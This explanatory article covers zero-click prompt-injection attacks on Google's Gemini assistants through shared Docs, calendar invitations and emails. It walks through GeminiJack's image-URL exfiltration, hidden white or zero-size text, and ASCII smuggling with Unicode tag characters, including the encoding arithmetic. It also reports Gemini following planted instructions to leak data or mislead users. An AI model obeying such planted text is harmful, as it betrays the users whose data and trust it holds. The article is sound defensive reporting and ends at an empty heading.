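# Zero-click data theft through shared files in Google Workspace and Gemini Enterprise

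## What is zero-click data theft through a shared file?

Zero-click data theft through a shared file is an attack on people who let an AI assistant search their work. An outsider writes instructions into a document, calendar invitation or email and sends it to someone whose account the assistant can read. Later, while answering an ordinary question, the assistant reads the instructions, follows them as if the user had written them, and sends private information to the outsider. Researchers have demonstrated several such attacks on Gemini, Google's name for both its AI models and the assistants it builds on them.

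GeminiJack is one example. The security company Noma Security found it in June 2025 in Google's search assistant for companies. An outsider shares a harmless-looking Google Doc with an employee, who doesn't have to open it. Later the employee asks the assistant something like "show me our budgets", the example in Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*. The assistant searches the company's files, and the results include the outsider's document. It contains hidden instructions for the assistant to search everything the employee can read for sensitive terms and write the findings into the web address of an image. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, the employee's browser then requests that image, which sends the findings to the outsider's server.

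### Instructions and data in one stream

A large language model, the kind of program behind Gemini, writes each reply from its context window, which is all the text available to it at that moment: the question, the earlier conversation, the product's instructions and anything the product has fetched to help with the answer. The model itself does not store anyone's files.

The usual method of fetching is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Google Cloud's *Agent Search on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains as a language model joined to a search engine. Before any question arrives, the search engine cuts documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and stores the results in an index. When a question comes in, the engine converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest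 numbers, and copies them into the context window. Because this comparison ignores authorship, a stranger's page about budgets can rank as high as the finance department's unless the product also weighs who wrote each passage.

Gemini can also look up data without searching by meaning. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) examined Gemini's web and phone apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant in early 2025. When a user asked about upcoming meetings, a coordinating model called a separate calendar component, which looked up the events and returned the results, including event titles written by outsiders. An attacker's text can therefore end up in the context window with the user's question, just as it can when Gemini searches by meaning.

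If those words are instructions and the model follows them, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the commands into the assistant. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as typical carriers. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits the term to Kai Greshake and colleagues at NVIDIA.

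A model can follow instructions in a stranger's document because it receives everything in the context window as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what should come next. A product can put labels around a retrieved document to mark it as reference material, but the labels are more text in the same sequence, and the model has only learned tendencies about how to treat them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt. The Record gave an example from recruitment in which a candidate hides a request for approval in a CV, and the screening system acts on the request instead of only reading it.

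Mixing data with commands is a mistake older than AI. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares it to the old telephone network, where control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller who could whistle the right tone could operate the switch. AT&T ended this by redesigning the switch, and in the 1980s a standard called Signaling System 7 moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately.

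Nobody has an equivalent way to separate instructions from data in language models. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the NCSC's view that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models on examples of such attacks and reported that they resisted better afterwards. Such training makes a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it doesn't separate instructions from data.

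### Four conditions

Getting a model to follow a planted instruction is only part of a theft. Four things have to happen, in this order:

1. The item arrives somewhere Gemini can search.
2. Gemini retrieves it, so that its text enters the context window.
3. Gemini obeys it.
4. An exit channel is open, meaning some feature that carries data out to a place the attacker can read.

In GeminiJack, an attacker shared a document with the target, and a question about budgets led Gemini Enterprise to retrieve it. Gemini then followed the document's instructions to search for sensitive terms, and an image carried the data out.

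If any one of the four is missing, the outsider gets nothing. An invitation can't do harm in a calendar it never reaches, and Google Calendar has a setting that automatically adds invitations only from senders the user knows. A document that reaches the account but never matches a question has no effect. Administrators of Google Workspace, the company's suite of office applications, can also stop Gemini from searching Gmail, Drive, Calendar or Chat. This leaves a smaller opening, because users can still ask about a file they have open or have linked in their question, according to Google's privacy guide for Workspace customers, updated in May 2026.

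If the text gets into the context window but the model ignores it, the user receives a normal answer. If the model follows the text but has no way to send data out, the answer may be wrong or strange, but only the user, who is already entitled to see the private material, will see it. Google relied on this last point in June 2025, when it wrote that Gemini would not display images from external addresses and that the method used to send data out in EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, therefore did not apply.

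The chance of a theft is a product of four probabilities:

P(theft) = P(arrival) × P(retrieval, given arrival) × P(obedience, given retrieval) × P(open exit, given obedience)

A defence that makes any one of the four conditions impossible stops the theft, because the whole product is then zero. A defence that only makes a condition less likely lets the attacker try again, and Nassi and colleagues point out that reaching more victims only takes sending more invitations or emails. If one attempt in a hundred worked (an invented figure), an attacker who wrote to two hundred people could expect two thefts.

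### Why access permissions do not help

Gemini respects the controls companies set on who may open which file. Google promises Workspace customers that Gemini will not retrieve a document or email the user has no access to, and Google Cloud advertises "permissions-aware access" in its product for companies. It is natural to expect these controls to stop an outsider.

Both statements can be true while the theft goes ahead. Gemini requests the budget file on the employee's behalf and with the employee's rights, so the outsider never has to. The system confirms that the employee may read the file, but it doesn't check what prompted Gemini to open it. The outsider only needs to put text in front of Gemini, which anyone who can send an email can do.

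Security engineers call this arrangement a confused deputy, meaning a program with broad rights that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them. The NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because the confusion comes from how they process text rather than from a bug in one product's code.

Permissions limit the size of the loss. An assistant working for a new recruit with access to three folders can leak only those folders, while a finance director's assistant can leak far more. Companies can also keep files out of Gemini's reach by encrypting them with keys that Google does not hold, or by barring users from downloading, copying and printing them. These are good reasons to tidy up who can see what inside a company, but the same attack still works on any file Gemini can read.

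### Which Gemini?

Whether the four conditions hold depends on the product, and Google has several with similar names.

The Gemini app is the general chat assistant, available at gemini.google.com, on phones and in the Chrome browser. It can search a user's Gmail, Drive and Calendar once the user connects them. Gemini in Workspace is the assistant inside the office applications, where it appears as a panel beside a document or inbox. Gemini Enterprise, a separate product from Google's cloud division, searches and acts across a company's connected data, including non-Google systems such as Microsoft SharePoint, Jira and ServiceNow. Developers use Vertex AI Search to build search engines over their own organisation's data, with RAG built in.

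Google's post of 13 June 2025 about blocking external images uses "Gemini" to mean Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app. In the same month, Noma found that an external image could carry data out of the enterprise product. This doesn't contradict Google's post, because the protection covered fewer products than the name "Gemini" suggests.

When Noma made its discovery, Gemini Enterprise was still called Google Agentspace, which Google Cloud had introduced as a company-branded search agent for employees. On 9 October 2025, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, presented Gemini Enterprise as a new "front door for AI in the workplace" in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise* (Kurian, 2025). According to an entry of the same date in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes*, the Agentspace application was renamed Gemini Enterprise. Google has since added the new name to the titles of older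 entries, so a note from June 2025 can be titled "Gemini Enterprise" but describe Agentspace assistants. News reports on GeminiJack came out in December 2025 and use the later name.

Those release notes also show how closely the enterprise product was then tied to Vertex AI Search. An entry dated 2 July 2025, under the Gemini Enterprise heading, describes how to search for an exact phrase and identifies Vertex AI Search as the system that does the matching. This helps explain why Noma's finding concerned both products, which Google separated afterwards.

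Google changed the names again in 2026. It turned Vertex AI, its wider platform for building AI applications, into Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which THE Journal's *Google Announces New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) called "a significant rebranding". Vertex AI Search is becoming Agent Search. "Gemini Enterprise" can now mean the assistant that employees use or form the first half of the developer platform's name. Kurian (2026), in *Welcome to Google Cloud Next ‘26*, lists the two separately as the Gemini Enterprise app and the Agent Platform.

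### Zero clicks, one click or half a click

In the older, stricter sense, a zero-click attack requires no action from the victim. For example, a phone can be compromised just by receiving a message. Most attacks on Gemini do not meet this definition, because they take effect only when the victim asks the assistant a question.

Noma nevertheless calls GeminiJack zero-click. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains that this is because the attack starts by itself when the target completes a routine search. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* goes further, saying the method "did not require any user interaction". That is only partly right, because the employee doesn't have to open the attacker's document but does have to use the assistant. These attacks are zero-click in the narrower sense that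 the victim takes no action on the attacker's item, though the victim may still have to ask the assistant an ordinary question.

Nassi and colleagues coined the term "1/2-click" for their own calendar and email attacks because they had reservations about calling them "zero-click". The victim must ask Gemini about meetings or messages, which can be counted as one click. But the average person checks meetings and messages several times a day without any prompting from an attacker, so the attack can also be counted as zero-click.

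Their scoring system is a little stricter than their slogan about what counts as zero-click. It rates an attack's likelihood by averaging six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. One factor is how much the victim has to do. An attack that needs no interaction scores 3, and one triggered by a frequent action, such as asking about the next meetings, scores 2. They gave their own data thefts a 2. With the values they describe for the other five factors (3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge and 3 for preparation time), the average is 2.5, above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". Scoring the attacks as true zero-clicks would have raised the average to about 2.7 without changing the rating.

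The same scale gives a 1 to attacks that depend on an infrequent request. The paper's example is asking Gemini to show recent Google Docs. That score lowers the average to about 2.3, or "likely". This lower rating applies more to planted documents than to invitations, because people ask about their next meeting every day but about a particular subject only now and then.

Both readings are partly right. "Zero-click" is the better description for the person under attack, because there is no suspicious link to refuse and so the usual advice about not clicking doesn't help. The question still matters to the attacker, who can't control when it will be asked, or whether it will be asked at all.

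Some uses of Gemini don't require the user to ask a question. According to Information Security Buzz, the researchers behind the invitation attacks expected variants that need no user interaction. In December 2025, Google Cloud began a preview of Gemini Enterprise agents that run on a schedule. They carry out personal tasks automatically and pause for approval when an action involves other people. If such an agent read a planted document during a scheduled run, the attack would be zero-click in the strict sense too.

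## How does an outsider's file, invitation or email come within Gemini's reach?

The first two conditions for a theft, arrival and retrieval, depend largely on settings that Google designed for people who share work. Google's *What controls Gemini’s access to Workspace data* states that Gemini in Workspace "has the same access to Workspace data as you do". Google's examples are Drive files that other people have shared with the user and Calendar events the user can view. So if a stranger can put an item in someone's account, Gemini can usually access it. Drive, Calendar and Gmail differ in how much they let a stranger add.

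### Drive

A sender needs only a person's email address to share a Drive file with them. The file appears in the recipient's "Shared with me" list, with no need for them to accept it.

Google's rule depends on permission, which the sender grants by sharing the file, so the file becomes searchable as soon as the sender shares it. None of the exceptions Google lists concerns files the user has never opened. In 2025, the GeminiJack attack confirmed this reach for the enterprise product, using an outsider's document that the employee never opened. The rule predates today's products. When the Gemini app's connection to Drive was still in open beta, Google (2024) said it covered files that users owned or that others had shared with them, but not shared drives, which a team owns together.

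Blocking downloading, copying and printing can keep a company's own files out of Gemini's reach, but it doesn't keep out a planted file, because the attacker owns that file and has no reason to turn the restriction on.

People with personal accounts can block a sender in Drive after a file arrives, using a feature Google (2021) introduced. Blocking stops the sender from sharing anything more with them and removes everything the sender has already shared. Emails that announce a shared file include a link for blocking the sender. The block applies to only one account, so an attacker can open another, and administrators cannot block people on their users' behalf.

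Drive also has a spam folder. According to Google's *Mark or unmark spam in Drive*, Drive automatically moves files there when its classifiers rate them very likely to be unwanted, and users can report others by hand. Reported files no longer appear in Drive's search and suggestions, and Drive deletes them after 30 days. Google doesn't say in the guide whether Gemini also excludes them. Users can't report files that they or their colleagues own, including a document planted from a colleague's hijacked account.

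Google's *Manage external sharing for your organization* explains how an administrator can turn sharing with outsiders on or off, or limit it to trusted domains. These settings mainly control what employees send out. An administrator who turns external sharing off can also block incoming files, but unless they choose that option, the company can still receive strangers' documents. Changes can take 24 hours, during which Drive may switch between the old and new settings.

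Google's guide describes these choices without naming the default. BetterCloud, which sells software for managing such accounts, listed the default as "on" in a guide written when the suite was still called Google Apps. The same guide recommended a "low-risk" option that let employees work on outsiders' documents but share their own only with listed domains. That advice was reasonable when the main worry was employees sending files out and only people read incoming files.

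By default, Drive puts an "External" label on files that someone outside the company owns or can open. The label may warn an employee who looks at the file, but a planted file can work without anyone looking at it. Drive also omits the label when one of the company's own Google Groups has access, even if the group includes outsiders.

None of these incoming controls helps if the outsider can already edit a document the company uses, because an edit needs no new share. The document also already has a title and subject that employees ask about. Infosecurity Magazine describes GeminiJack's instructions as sitting in "a shared or externally contributed document", which includes this case.

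### Calendar

An invitation can go onto a calendar before the recipient has answered it, or even seen it. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* gives users three options:

- **From everyone.** Calendar adds every invitation sent directly to the user's address. If the invitation went to a Google Group, the user has to respond by email first.
- **Only if the sender is known.** Calendar adds the event if the sender is in the user's contacts, belongs to the same organisation or has interacted with the user before. Other invitations arrive only as emails.
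- **When I respond to the invitation in email.** Calendar adds nothing until the user replies.

Google doesn't define "interacted with" in the guide, which leaves the test loose, but it explains that once a user has interacted with a sender, Calendar automatically adds that sender's future invitations. An attacker might therefore pass the test by sending a harmless email and getting a reply. An attacker who had taken over a colleague's account would pass it immediately.

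Google warns that the second option "might reveal to senders that they aren't in your contacts", which a journalist or a lawyer, for example, might prefer not to disclose. Google gives no such warning for the third option, which keeps more off the calendar but means answering every invitation by email.

Under either of the stricter options, the invitation still arrives in Gmail, where Gemini may also search. A question about tomorrow's meetings, the most dependable trigger, would no longer lead Gemini to the planted event, but a question about recent emails might still lead it to the invitation's text.

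Google Calendar's default setting for adding invitations in organisations is "From everyone", according to thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of a Google announcement from August 2026. Administrators could previously change only the default, and any user could override it. On 14 August 2026, Google began letting administrators limit which of the three options their users may choose. The summary lists malicious content in invitations among the risks that the new control helps reduce.

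The default for personal accounts is unclear, and Google's guide doesn't specify it. According to Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, Calendar by default leaves out events from people the user hasn't dealt with before. Figueiredo, writing for the scheduling service Zeeg, reports that the known-sender option is on by default "for some users". Neither source distinguishes personal accounts from company ones, so users can only be sure by checking their own settings.

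Changing the setting affects only new invitations, and Google's *Automatically add events to calendars* states that the same is true of the organisation-wide default. An event planted before the change therefore stays on the calendar. In August 2026, Google added user blocking to Calendar, which removes the current event and also stops further invitations from that person (Google, 2026). Android Authority's *Google Calendar finally lets you ban that co-worker who's always spamming you* (2026) reported that the feature was rolling out to Workspace customers and Workspace Individual subscribers, but did not list ordinary personal accounts.

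Google Calendar can show people with access to someone's calendar the invitations its owner hasn't answered, including those from unknown senders. Gemini can use events its user can view, so an invitation sent to a director could conceivably reach Gemini when the director's secretary uses it. Google doesn't say whether Gemini looks up these pending invitations. The calendar's owner can turn off the option that lets others see them.

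### Gmail

Email is the easiest of the three for an outsider to use because inboxes accept messages from strangers. Gmail diverts suspected spam, but an ordinary-looking message can arrive without the recipient's approval. The useful Gmail settings are therefore the ones that control whether Gemini searches the mailbox.

For organisations, Gmail search is on by default. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* explains how an administrator can turn it off, and that users may then lose the AI-written summaries in Gmail's search results and a feature called AI Inbox. An individual user can turn off Workspace's "smart features", the setting that lets Google use a person's data across its applications, but this disables every Gemini in Workspace feature.

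If someone gives a colleague access to their inbox, Google doesn't let Gemini read those messages for the colleague. An attacker who wants to reach the colleague's Gemini by email therefore has to write to the colleague directly.

An attachment can also put text within Gemini's reach without anyone sharing a file through Drive. AI Overviews, the short answers Gemini writes to searches in Drive, can draw on attachments and links from Gmail, Chat and Calendar as well as Drive files. Users can exclude any of these sources, but doing so affects only the overviews and Gemini's natural-language file search, not Drive's standard search results.

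### Where each version of Gemini searches by default

A planted email can reach Gemini through a question asked outside Gmail. In April 2026 Google announced Workspace Intelligence, which searches Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive for material that Gemini in Workspace can use. According to Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026), users no longer have to supply the context for each request. In an example from Google's administrator guide, a user in Docs asks Gemini for an update on "Project X", and Gemini consults meeting notes, documents and chat discussions about the project without the user naming any of them.

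On the same day, Google's *Ask Gemini in Drive now generally available* (2026) announced a similar kind of search in Drive for business customers and for individual subscribers to Google AI Pro or Ultra. New conversations there search Drive, Gmail, Chat and Calendar by default, but not the web. Web search may be off partly because strangers write much of the web, but strangers can also send email to the inboxes Gemini searches. In late August 2026 Google introduced Ask Gemini in Chat, which can also search Gmail, Drive and Calendar.

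Because these searches cross between applications, turning off Gemini in one application does not necessarily stop it from reading that application's files. In Google's example, a company turns off Gemini in Drive and Docs, but employees can still use Gemini in Gmail to ask about a spreadsheet they own. The source switches in Workspace Intelligence limit this access better, but Gemini can still read items that the user names or has open. The switches can take 48 hours to work, and Google recommends leaving every source on.

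Those switches also don't apply to the Gemini app, which has its own. When Google released the app's connection to Workspace data for general use in May 2025, it turned access on by default for organisations whose administrators hadn't already chosen a setting. The connection works only if users also let the app keep a record of their activity and leave on the smart features that share Workspace data with other Google products.

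Under Google's current instructions for the Gemini app, a user who wants it to draw on Workspace content has to mention Workspace, or a service or type of content such as email, documents or events, at the start of each new conversation, but not in follow-up questions. A general question about a project is therefore less likely to bring in a stranger's email in the Gemini app than in Gemini in Workspace, though the difference disappears once the user asks to see recent messages. The app also can't read comments or images in Docs or Gmail, so it can't pick up instructions placed there.

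### Gemini Enterprise

In Gemini Enterprise, an administrator decides in advance what the assistant can search. According to Google's *Connect to Gmail*, written when the product was still called Agentspace, the administrator creates a "data store" that connects to the company's Gmail, then attaches it to the search application that employees use. Noma's researchers told Infosecurity Magazine that, after this setup, the system "has persistent access to these data sources for all user queries". When an employee asks about budgets, the assistant therefore searches email too, even if the employee doesn't mention it.

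The current instructions for connecting Google Drive follow the same pattern. The administrator creates the data store, builds an application and connects the two, and each employee then authorises access to their own Drive. When the employee enters a query, Gemini Enterprise sends it to Drive's search interface and combines the results with those from other sources. It doesn't copy the files into its own index, whereas a system like the one described earlier would convert every document into embeddings before searching.

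Administrators can narrow the search by listing folders or shared drives to include or exclude. An inclusion list protects better against outsiders' files. If the data store covers only the company's own shared drives, a document that an outsider shares with an employee should fall outside it. An exclusion list would keep that document out only if the administrator knew in advance where it would be.

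The setup instructions also tell administrators to make documents accessible by either keeping them in a shared drive that the company's domain owns or giving ownership to someone in the domain. An outsider's document would meet neither condition. But Google presents these steps as a way to make wanted files available, and doesn't state that the search excludes all others. Noma found in June 2025 that the product did retrieve a document shared by an outsider, which is a reason not to rely on these conditions to keep such documents out.

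Personal Gmail accounts and members of other organisations can't search a company's Workspace data stores. However, an attacker only needs to send something to a person who can.

A company can also block Gemini Enterprise's access to Workspace data from within Workspace. Google's *Turn Gemini Enterprise on or off for users* describes a checkbox that controls this access, with separate settings for the Business edition and the larger editions. In April 2026, Google moved these controls to the "Generative AI" part of the administrators' console and kept each company's existing choices. Agents have another setting, which allows access by default, according to Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*.

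### Why Gemini picks one item over another

Gemini won't necessarily use every item it can search. A long-standing account may hold thousands of emails and files, and only a few can fit in the context window for any one question. According to Google's help page on sources, if the sources contain too much text, Gemini may base its answer on only some of it.

When a question is about a particular topic, whether the search finds a document depends partly on the words in it. For Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud says that Drive makes only the first megabyte of a file's text and formatting searchable. This rarely limits an attacker, because a short planted document needs far less than a megabyte.

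The best-documented test of matching on Drive is in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, published in September 2024 by Martin and Yeung of the security company HiddenLayer. They had noticed that instructions they planted in a Google Slides presentation sometimes also affected Gemini's answers in Drive, so they made a series of attempts on the Gemini panel beside Drive to find out how far this went.

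They began with two documents in one account. The first was a rant about bananas. The second had an unrelated title and contained instructions adapted from an earlier prank, which had made Gemini replace its summary of a presentation with a poem. When they asked Gemini to summarise the banana document, it produced the output that the second document called for, even though they hadn't asked about that document.

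Next they shared the document containing the instructions, still titled "Chopin", with a second account that had no file about bananas. From that account, they asked Gemini for a summary of the banana document. Gemini answered that there were no such documents, but below the answer it suggested that the user ask for a summary of the shared file. The search had found the outsider's document, even though the instructions in it hadn't affected the reply.

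For the last attempt, the researchers created a banana document in the sharing account and renamed the shared file to refer directly to bananas. They then asked Gemini in the receiving account to summarise it. This time Gemini followed the planted instructions, so a file from another account had changed the answer. They had reported other injections from the same work to Google, which treated those as intended behaviour.

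The test shows that the name of a shared file could affect whether Gemini used it, but not how often this would happen to a real user. Martin and Yeung don't say how many attempts they made. The receiving account had no other banana document for Gemini to use instead of the planted one, whereas an employee's Drive would probably hold many genuine files about budgets. The attack changed only what the user read, and no private data left the account.

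Many everyday requests don't name a subject. "What's on my calendar today?", one of Google's examples for the Gemini app, asks for any events on that date. An attacker chooses the date of an invitation and when an email arrives, so they can time a planted item to match requests for today's meetings or the latest messages, whatever its subject. Nassi and colleagues relied on such requests in their 2025 attacks on the Gemini app and Google Assistant. However, Google warns that the Gemini app sometimes answers from an older email when a newer one exists, so a recent email isn't certain to be used.

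Gemini can also read an item that the user never asked it to find. In Martin and Yeung's tests, the panel in Slides summarised a presentation as soon as someone opened it, before they asked anything. With Workspace Intelligence, a request to draft a report can start a search across several applications, and the user may not realise that Gemini is reading through their inbox to write it.

Google has not published how Gemini now weighs a stranger's unopened file against a colleague's. It says Gemini uses a person's "data and activity from across Workspace apps" to decide which information is most relevant. If activity includes opening and editing files, a document the user has never opened should usually rank below one they worked on yesterday. Planted files would then be less likely to reach the context window, but this would help least on subjects where the user has few files of their own.

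Gemini lists sources below its answer, so users can check which files it drew on, and an unfamiliar name could reveal a planted document. But Google warns that Gemini may omit a source it used or cite one it didn't, and the list appears only after Gemini has read the document.

HiddenLayer tested the 2024 version of the Drive panel, and Google has since begun filtering harmful instructions out of the items Gemini retrieves. But the permission that made the test possible still exists. According to Google's current guide for administrators, Workspace Intelligence can use files that others have shared with a user, even if the person who shared them can't use it themselves.

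## How are instructions hidden from people but left readable to Gemini?

An outsider's file may sit in a user's account for weeks before Gemini retrieves it, and the user may open it in the meantime. A user who finds instructions addressed to an AI assistant will probably delete the file. Attackers therefore look for ways to write instructions that Gemini can read but the user can't see.

Attackers can hide instructions from people but not from Gemini because applications store text in one form and display it in another. An email usually travels as HTML, the code behind web pages, which mixes the words of the message with directions about their size, colour and position. Gmail follows those directions to display the message. For Gemini, software copies the text from the stored message into the context window, sometimes with the HTML still around it. Gemini can therefore read words that are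 in the stored message but that Gmail doesn't visibly display to the recipient.

### Text that the page doesn't show

The simplest methods use formatting. White text on a white page remains in the file, but it leaves a blank gap and shows up when a reader selects it. Text with a font size of zero takes up no space, so it leaves no gap. An attacker can also make text fully transparent or position it off the screen.

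Other instructions need no disguise because they sit where people seldom look. Speaker notes appear below a slide in the editor but not in the slideshow, so someone who only watches the presentation never sees them. A calendar cuts long event titles to fit a small box and shows descriptions only when someone opens the event. Red Hot Cyber's *Google fixes critical bug in Gemini that allows tracking of users* (2025) identifies the event title as one hiding place in the invitation attacks by Nassi and colleagues. Particle.news' *Google Fixes Gemini Calendar Bug That Let Malicious Invites Hijack Data* adds another, an event beyond the five displayed in the user's view. A filter that checks for odd formatting would not flag any of these, since notes, titles and descriptions are normal parts of a file or event.

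### The July 2025 email demonstration

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described an attack on Gemini in Workspace that combined white text with a zero-size font. An unnamed researcher had submitted it to 0din, Mozilla's programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI systems.

The attacker sends an email with ordinary visible text and a hidden instruction for Gemini to end its reply with a warning. Tags around the instruction label it as coming from an administrator. The recipient opens the email, sees nothing odd and clicks "Summarize this email". Gemini writes the summary, then adds the attacker's warning that the user's Gmail password is no longer safe, along with a phone number to call. The email has no link or attachment for a spam filter to check.

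Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports that its writer repeated the attack and also got links to active phishing sites into the summary. A one-off accident is therefore unlikely, although neither account gives a success rate. Figueroa attributes the result partly to the administrator label, which Gemini supposedly treated as a higher-priority instruction. But the article doesn't compare emails with and without the label, so it's hard to know how much the label helped.

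The recipient had to open the attacker's email and ask for a summary, so this attack was not zero-click. It also took no data from the account. The attacker gained something only if the user believed the warning, rang the number and gave away a password. According to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025), Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

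The demonstration shows that in July 2025, Gmail's summary feature gave Gemini text that the reader couldn't see, and Gemini acted on it. Figueroa says Docs, Slides and Drive search are also exposed to the same technique, but shows no tests of them.

### Writing with characters that screens don't draw

A calendar title is plain text, with no colours or font sizes to exploit. It can still contain invisible characters.

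Computers store each character as a number, which the Unicode standard assigns. Unicode numbers start with "U+" and are in hexadecimal, a way of counting in sixteens that uses the letters A to F as extra digits. Capital A is U+0041.

In 2001 Unicode added a block of 128 positions called Tags, from U+E0000 to U+E007F, intended for invisibly marking which language a text was in. The block copies the layout of ASCII, the older set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Each printable ASCII character therefore has an invisible twin, and the gap between their numbers is always the same:

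invisible character = ordinary character + E0000

In decimal, E0000 is 917,504. Capital A, U+0041, becomes U+E0041. The word "lunch" works out as follows:

| Letter | Ordinary character | Invisible twin |
|---|---|---|
| l | U+006C | U+E006C |
| u | U+0075 | U+E0075 |
| n | U+006E | U+E006E |
| c | U+0063 | U+E0063 |
| h | U+0068 | U+E0068 |

If someone pasted those five twins after "Team meeting" in an event title, the calendar would still show "Team meeting", but the stored title would be five characters longer. Subtracting E0000 from each twin recovers the word "lunch". Security researchers call this technique ASCII smuggling, and it works as well for a paragraph as for a word.

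Promptfoo's *ASCII Smuggling for LLMs* quotes the Unicode emoji standard, under which software that doesn't support tags will "display any sequence of tag characters as invisible". But a reader commenting on Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) reported that Chrome had shown strings of visible characters in place of the hidden words.

A model receives text as numbers, not as shapes on a screen, so it can read characters that appear blank to people. Promptfoo says models can interpret tag characters because their training data contained them. But models differ a great deal in how readily they act on such text, as *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) found with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

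Each of Graves's tests combined a visible trivia question with an invisible instruction to reply with a different word. When the models had no tools and no hint that anything was hidden, none of them followed the invisible instruction more than 1.1% of the time. When they could run Python code but still had no hint, the rates ranged from 0 to 11%. When they had code and an explanation of the encoding, some followed the instruction 98 to 100% of the time, typically by writing a short program to decode the characters.

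An outsider who can only plant a document would normally get the low rates, because Graves put the explanation in the system prompt, the product's own instructions to the model, which an outsider can't usually edit. The outsider could explain the encoding in the document's visible text, but that would defeat the purpose of hiding the instructions. The low rates don't appear to apply to Gemini, which Graves didn't test. Other researchers have found that it reads tag characters without an explanation.

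### FireTail's tests

Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, tried tag characters on six assistants, and FireTail reported the results to Google on 18 September 2025. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* describes a prompt that looked like a request for five random words but also contained an invisible instruction to print "FireTail", which Gemini did. Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable too, while ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters.

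However, an assistant gives the same answer whether it removes the characters or its model can't read them. Graves later tested the models directly, without their chat applications. Even with code and decoding hints, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions written in tag characters, whereas Claude Opus 4 followed them every time. ChatGPT's good result may therefore come more from its model, and Claude's from a filter in its application, though the versions FireTail tested may have behaved differently.

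FireTail also tested invitations on Gemini connected to a Google Workspace calendar. In an extract its researcher vict0ni published, the calendar shows an event called "Meeting." but Gemini reads the title to the user as "Meeting. It is optional." An employee who relied on Gemini might skip a meeting they had to attend.

The researcher then used hidden text to replace other details, including the description. The text named Barack Obama as the organiser, moved the meeting to London and supplied a different link. It also included instructions for Gemini to leave out one email address and mention another. The invited user didn't have to accept the invitation for Gemini to pass on the false details.

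These results show spoofing, in which Gemini gives its own user false information. FireTail demonstrated three of the four conditions for a theft, since the invitation arrived, Gemini retrieved it and Gemini followed the hidden text, but it didn't demonstrate an exit channel. Cyber Security News reports that the inserted link gave the attacker "covert access to calendar data", but the researcher's extract shows only that Gemini repeated the link. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* quotes FireTail's warning that a hidden command in an email could make an assistant search the inbox and send out what it finds. That prediction is reasonable, but it wasn't a test result. Google treated the report as social engineering, meaning tricks played on people, and declined to fix the flaw.

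### Does Gemini remove the characters now?

Google had known about the weakness for almost nineteen months by then. According to *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, a 2025 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, it was first reported on 22 February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. Gemini models were less able to read tag characters at the time, but after Gemini 2.5 was released they frequently followed instructions written in them.

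In the post, Rehberger demonstrates this on Jules, Google's coding agent. He wrote a short task for Jules on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and added invisible instructions to it. Jules followed them, adding an extra function to the program and running it. The method didn't work every time.

Later in 2025, Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reported the same weakness in Antigravity, another Google coding tool, and called Gemini 3 "exceptional" at interpreting invisible instructions. The post states that Google had not fixed the problem in the model or in the API, which other software uses to access the model.

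Two sources from early 2026 report that Gemini can read hidden text, but neither directly retested Workspace. FireTail's *Peek a boo emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) lists Gemini as vulnerable to text hidden inside emoji, along with Grok on a second attempt, but not Meta's assistant, ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Claude. That method uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between two ways of drawing a symbol, so a filter for tag characters would not stop it. In February 2026, Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* still named Gemini among the models known to follow instructions written in tag characters, although its demonstrations used Claude.

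Such findings can go out of date quickly. In the same post, Rehberger reports that his attack worked on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but when he repeated it about a week later, on 10 February, Claude Code detected the invisible text and refused. Around the same time, he found no such protection in Anthropic's web application.

It is uncertain whether Gemini in Workspace strips tag characters today. The coding tools show that Gemini models could read them for much of 2025, but Google could remove them from emails and invitations before the text reaches the model. FireTail's calendar test showed that it wasn't doing so in September 2025, but Google has replaced the models since then. Without a newer test of Gmail, Drive or Calendar, a company has no good reason to assume that Google removes the characters.

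### Removing invisible characters

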